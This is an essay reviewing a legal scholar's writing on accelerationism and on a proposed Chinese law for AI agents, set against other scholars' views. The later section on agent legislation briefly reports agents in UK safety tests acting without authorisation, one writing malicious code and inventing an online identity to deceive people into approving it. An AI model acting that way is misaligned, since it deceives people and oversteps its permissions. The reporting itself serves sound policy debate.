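By March 2026, interest in AI agents had spread beyond specialists. *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (Liu, Qu and Ding, 2026) described that month how OpenClaw, an open-source agent developed by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, had become popular in China within weeks. It runs on a user's own computer, where it can manage documents, summarise email and write reports. Regulators warned that such broad access, with little oversight, put users' data at risk.

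### Strict regulation and accelerationism

Ji's essay in *Twenty-First Century* begins with an old disagreement over whether a machine can do everything a mind can. Descartes and Polanyi stressed uniquely human traits such as consciousness and knowledge that nobody can put into words. Leibniz thought everything was calculable, and Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do whatever humans do. Ji calls the first position humanist. He calls the second transhumanist or posthumanist because it allows for machines that live alongside people or replace them.

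He then places two opposed legal philosophies inside the second position. Normativists want strict regulation of AI research to prevent harm, and accelerationists want to push innovation forward. Ji sets normativism aside in a sentence, saying that plenty has been written about it, and devotes the rest of the essay to accelerationism, which legal theorists had mostly ignored. The reader therefore learns almost nothing about the case for strict regulation. Classing strict regulators as posthumanists is also odd, since most of them say they want to protect human beings. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives "human-centric" AI as one of its aims.

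Chen Yun (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理*, contrasts effective accelerationism, a recent and optimistic version of accelerationism, with "superalignment", the attempt to keep very powerful AI in line with human intentions. Chen presents engineering as the main counterweight to acceleration, whereas Ji gives that role to law.

Ji describes accelerationists as people who do not deny the dangers. The British scholar Benjamin Noys, who made the term an academic concept, defined it in 2010 as the view that if capitalism generates the forces that dissolve it, one should make capitalism more radical. Noys had in mind the philosopher Nick Land, whose "Meltdown" (1994) described technology and capitalism driving each other on until modern institutions collapse at the singularity, the point where AI overtakes human intelligence. Land welcomed that collapse as liberation. The left-wing accelerationists Alex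 Williams and Nick Srnicek argued in 2013 that capitalism holds technology back, and that faster progress could serve social change. Ji spends more time on Land's branch because he thinks it has reached the White House.

### From Nick Land to Washington

Ji next links Land to Curtis Yarvin, an American software engineer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Land built on Yarvin's ideas in a long 2012 essay, "The Dark Enlightenment". Both men describe the media, universities and Western elites as a "Cathedral" that enforces democratic values much as a church enforces doctrine. They propose replacing it with "neo-cameralism", named after the economic administration of eighteenth-century Prussia. A chief executive would run the state like a company, and decisions would follow market signals, technical systems and even algorithms instead of public opinion. People would have no "voice" in government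 but could "exit" to another state.

Ji points out that combining extreme libertarianism with enlightened despotism is paradoxical. He does not mention that the option to leave protects only people who can afford to move and can find a country that will take them.

Ji cites personal connections as evidence that these ideas reached power. Vice-President J. D. Vance has spoken admiringly of Yarvin and of the investor Peter Thiel, who backed Yarvin's movement, and Yarvin was a prominent guest at a dinner for Trump's second inauguration. Ji also cites the creation of the Department of Government Efficiency at Elon Musk's suggestion, the dismissal of more than 1,300 State Department employees, and the pardon of Ross Ulbricht, who founded the online drug market Silk Road.

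The personal connections are well documented, but they don't show that Yarvin's ideas caused the policies. Republicans wanted a smaller federal bureaucracy decades before Yarvin began blogging. In May 2024, Trump promised to free Ulbricht while seeking votes at a Libertarian Party convention. Ji also wrongly places Ulbricht's pardon after the State Department dismissals of July 2025. Trump signed it on 21 January 2025, the day after he took office.

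Ji then turns to effective accelerationism, which appeared around the time of ChatGPT. Its supporters want to build artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) as fast as possible. They argue that the second law of thermodynamics applies to society and makes the growth of "technocapital" a tendency of the universe. Ji reports this argument without testing it. It is a poor argument, because a law about entropy has no bearing on whether a legislature should require a safety test. Ji cites the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 for the movement's programme. The manifesto supports the lineage he traces better than he notices, because Andreessen names Land among its "patron saints".

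Ji writes that people generally regard Sam Altman of OpenAI, "and even Musk", as important supporters of effective accelerationism, but the description fits Musk less well. Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and in August 2024 he backed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The movement opposed both. Jin Yezi (September 2026) reported in *刘元春：为什么说AI治理的关口必须前移* that the economist Liu Yuanchun had cited Musk's warnings as a reason to regulate AI, though Liu was relying on second-hand accounts. Ji's case is better if one looks at what Musk has done, since Musk founded his own AI company in the year he signed the letter.

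The essay's account of Congress has a more serious gap. Ji says that in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed HR1, a bill banning states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. HR1 was in fact Trump's tax and spending bill, and the ban was one provision in it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Trump signed the bill without it three days later, three months before the Hong Kong forum. The Senate vote suggests that accelerationists had not captured Washington.

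Ji could reply by pointing to the White House framework of March 2026, which he also cites and which again proposed to override state rules. But Yao Xu told Southern People Weekly that the proposal had caused serious divisions even among Republicans.

Ji lists Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, among the technology leaders who have merged with state power. Yet he writes in a footnote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026, was so good at finding software flaws that it alarmed American agencies, which began to intervene. The date shows that Ji updated the text after his talk. In August, after the essay appeared, Yuan and Zhao (2026) interviewed He Bo, who heads the internet law centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发*. He Bo cited recent American export controls on two Anthropic models as a sign that governments were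 stepping in much earlier.

Ji ends by asking whether this "broligarchy" of technology leaders and the state marks a new Washington Consensus. The old one spread abroad, but Yao doubts that other countries will adopt the American framework, because few have both such a strong AI industry and a comparable division of power between central and state governments. American technology may well spread further than American deregulation.

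Ji also says little about China. He notes that Land and Yarvin admire Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai, and that Land moved to Shanghai and seems to have found his ideal in its skyscrapers, AI conference and smart-city projects. But Ji, who advises Shanghai's AI pilot zone, does not ask whether China's industrial policy is accelerationist too, though it would have been a natural question.

Ji concludes that AI research must cover not only technology, facilities and industry but also the evolution of social norms and new designs for the state and the legal system. He bases this on Land's claim that nobody living before the singularity can describe what follows it. But if Land is right, nobody can design institutions for that world either, so Ji's advice makes sense only if Land is at least partly wrong. The conclusion doesn't depend on the singularity, however, since software that signs contracts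 is reason enough to re-examine contract law.

### Governance as a marathon

The only detailed account of the Shanghai keynote is *Why AI Governance is a Marathon*, a blog post of 26 May 2026 from the United Nations University, whose AI network Ji co-chairs. It doesn't date the speech. It cites a Guangzhou Daily piece of 6 May with the marathon comparison in the headline, so Ji was using the comparison by then. It also cites a report of his keynote at a Global Data Week, which may be the same speech or a different one.

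Ji argued that technology is changing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. Agents can now carry out multi-step tasks and move between platforms, and automated systems have already bypassed security procedures and gained access to financial information. The post supports this with Geoffrey Hinton's remark that AI is "a very fast car with no steering wheel". UN News' *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* (2026) also reports the remark, along with Hinton's view that regulation must provide the wheel.

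In the speech, Ji argues against universal AI ethics. Moral values differ between civilisations, so he thinks a single global code would be fragile and cause political conflict. He prefers "goal alignment", meaning that systems should be predictable, auditable, controllable and safe in any jurisdiction. This is a practical basis for agreement between governments that distrust each other, but it still requires ethical judgments. The sentencing tool in the theft example would be predictable and auditable and still discriminate against migrants. Someone also has to decide which goals a system may pursue, and "controllable" does not specify who should control it.

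Ji divides the work of governance among three groups:

- **Governments** set enforceable minimum rules, including safety thresholds for sending data abroad, and work with companies on supervised trials and audits.
- **Companies** build those rules into their engineering and follow international technical standards.
- **International organisations** make national standards compatible and help countries recognise one another's certificates.

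Much of this is more about data than AI. The post's comparison of regions describes European regulation through its laws on data and online platforms, without mentioning the AI Act. The post also defines accelerationism as the idea that technology outpaces law and politics, which almost anyone could accept, whereas Ji's essay uses the word for people who want this to happen.

Ji based the marathon comparison on the Industrial Revolution. He said that law and corporate institutions took decades to settle afterwards, and he expects the governance of superintelligence to need similar patience. That is a sensible warning against expecting one statute to be enough. But factory workers suffered injuries and early deaths during those decades, and AI is moving faster than steam did. Zhang Shizong, of a Chinese standards institute, said at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference that large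 models double in capability every three to six months, according to Yuan and Zhao. Taken literally, that means four to eight doublings, or a 16- to 256-fold increase, in the two years a bill might take. It is unclear what Zhang was measuring, but even the slower rate leaves little time for the patient approach Ji expects.

### The call for a law on agents

Ji's article on agents, which Caixin published on 15 June, instead emphasises acting soon. The line under its headline calls for timely legislation specific to agents. This is compatible with the marathon speech, since a government can pass one narrow law quickly and still expect the wider rebuilding of institutions to take decades.

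Ji argues that AI agents differ in kind from earlier software. He compares a chatbot to an adviser who talks but does not act, and an older software agent to a helper who mechanically follows orders. An AI agent receives a goal, decides for itself which tools to use and when, remembers what happened, and learns by trial and error. He calls this a leap from passive tool to acting subject. When several agents work together, they form networks whose behaviour nobody can predict from the individual agents, so he considers these networks much harder to govern than a single agent.

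A hypothetical purchase shows why these features create legal problems. A woman tells her agent to buy a printer for under 2,000 yuan. A shop's agent has learned from thousands of sales that buyers' agents compare only the upfront price, so it offers a printer for 1,900 yuan with a compulsory ink subscription at 60 yuan a month for a year. Her agent accepts. She now owes 2,620 yuan, although she never saw the offer and nobody at the shop wrote it.

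Chinese contract law already lets a party ask a court to set aside a deal made under a serious misunderstanding. But it's hard to say who misunderstood what here, because the agent chose the means. She would also struggle to prove how the shop's agent had arrived at its offer, because one system had learned to exploit another.

The freely available part of the article covers definitions but not what the statute should contain. The best clue is the keynote's call for agents to be auditable and controllable, which would presumably mean requiring records of what they do and a way to stop them. It is unclear whether Ji wants agents to have any legal status of their own. The term "acting subject" might suggest that he does, but he may only be describing how they behave.

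### Other ways to legislate for agents

Events soon supported part of Ji's description. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions during safety tests, as Yuan and Zhao reported. In the worst incident, an agent wrote malicious code and invented an online identity to persuade real people to approve it, though no one had prompted it to deceive. Xie and Zhao (2026) reported in *当AI开始替你决策，犯错了谁担责？* that the Guangzhou Internet Court had heard a case involving an agent in April. They also interviewed Zhong Chun of Jinan University, who wanted regulators to shift their attention from the content AI systems generate to the actions they take.

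He Bo, by contrast, concluded from the same British tests that China already had the basic legal framework for AI and mainly needed to enforce it. For the woman with the printer, firmly applying consumer and contract law might well be enough. Enforcing existing law would help less with two agents whose joint behaviour no one had planned.

Sun Xiaoxia, who spoke at the same Hong Kong forum as Ji, rejects legislation built around lists of risks. Sun thinks people exaggerate the danger by imagining that bias, unemployment and runaway superintelligence will all arrive together, though the chance of all three can't exceed the chance of any one of them. In Sun's view, most real risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do (能), how well it can judge (智) and the task people give it (事). For example, a highly autonomous model whose decisions cannot be explained may be acceptable in a game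 but not in a hospital.

Sun would therefore vary the rules by field. Courts and schools should put human judgement before efficiency. In medicine and driving, a system's capability and judgement should both meet fixed safety standards. Finance and public administration should put fairness and auditing first, while media and industry could favour efficiency as long as they respect copyright, truth and labour protection.

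Sorting agents by field makes finer distinctions than a single law for everything called an agent, and it avoids treating software as a person just because it acts like one. Its weakness is that a general-purpose agent does not stay in one field. OpenClaw, for example, might summarise a medical letter, pay a bill and draft a court complaint. Sun recognises this problem and wants the law to consider a system's maturity as well, but admits that scholars have no agreed test of when a system has real judgement. Ji's focus on the agent itself deals better with agents that work across fields.

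Yao Xu, who prefers small steps to one big law, told Southern People Weekly that China should keep adjusting existing rules, such as the registration system under which nearly 800 models had already been filed. A short law on agents could fit that approach if the legislature made it easy to amend. Liability is harder to reconcile. Yao observed that countries place most of it on whoever offers the product or application, partly because the developers of open-source models can't control how others use them. But someone who installs an open-source agent at home may have no application provider to sue, so that principle could leave the user with the whole loss. This is one of the better reasons for agent-specific rules.

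Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, wants a larger measure than Ji does. On 20 September 2026 Li called for faster work on a basic AI law, as Chen Bin (2026) reported in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*. Li also said that a legal system for agents needs identity, authorisation, records and control. In the printer purchase, these would establish whose agents made the deal, whether 2,000 yuan was a limit on the price or on total spending, how the shop's agent chose its offer, and how the buyer could have stopped the purchase. Records matter most in court, because the Supreme People's Court's new evidence rule counts against a company that withholds its data but helps much less if the system never kept any.

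None of this requires a basic law, and Li's case for one depends more on the many other areas of law that agents disrupt, from property to platform liability. Identity requirements would also be hard to enforce for software that anyone can download and alter.

Nine days before Ji's article, scholars and company lawyers argued over the same choice at Tongji University in Shanghai. Fudan University's *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026) records that Huang Daoli, of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, supported dedicated agent legislation alongside existing law and wanted to pair a technical identity for each agent with rules on who is legally responsible for it. In a talk titled "Painting Ghosts Is Easiest", Zhou Hanhua warned against the illusion that legislation can prevent extreme risks. Wang Linghao urged restraint. Li Xueyao, from Ji's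 own law school, asked whether agents had really disrupted legal theory and questioned how useful the new theories were in practice.

Ji's language of emergence and self-creating systems identifies a real problem with groups of agents but gives judges little help in deciding cases. A duty to keep logs is much easier to defend, for the same reason as a rule requiring brakes on cars. Courts in 2026 had too little experience to support rules on agents' legal status, or on who pays when two agents produce a result nobody intended.

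The official plans allow for either kind of law. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) quotes the State Council's plan for the year as calling for "comprehensive" legislation (综合性立法), which points more towards a single statute than the wording in English summaries of the plan did. The plan also calls for rules on important uses of AI. Under the national legislature's plan, however, the responsible bodies are only to continue research and drafting, and whether a bill is debated depends on circumstances. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that China should keep making laws for particular fields first and pass a unified one when it understands the technology, its uses and the existing rules well enough. A law on agents would fit that sequence, but the passages the newspaper quotes from the two plans don't mention agents.
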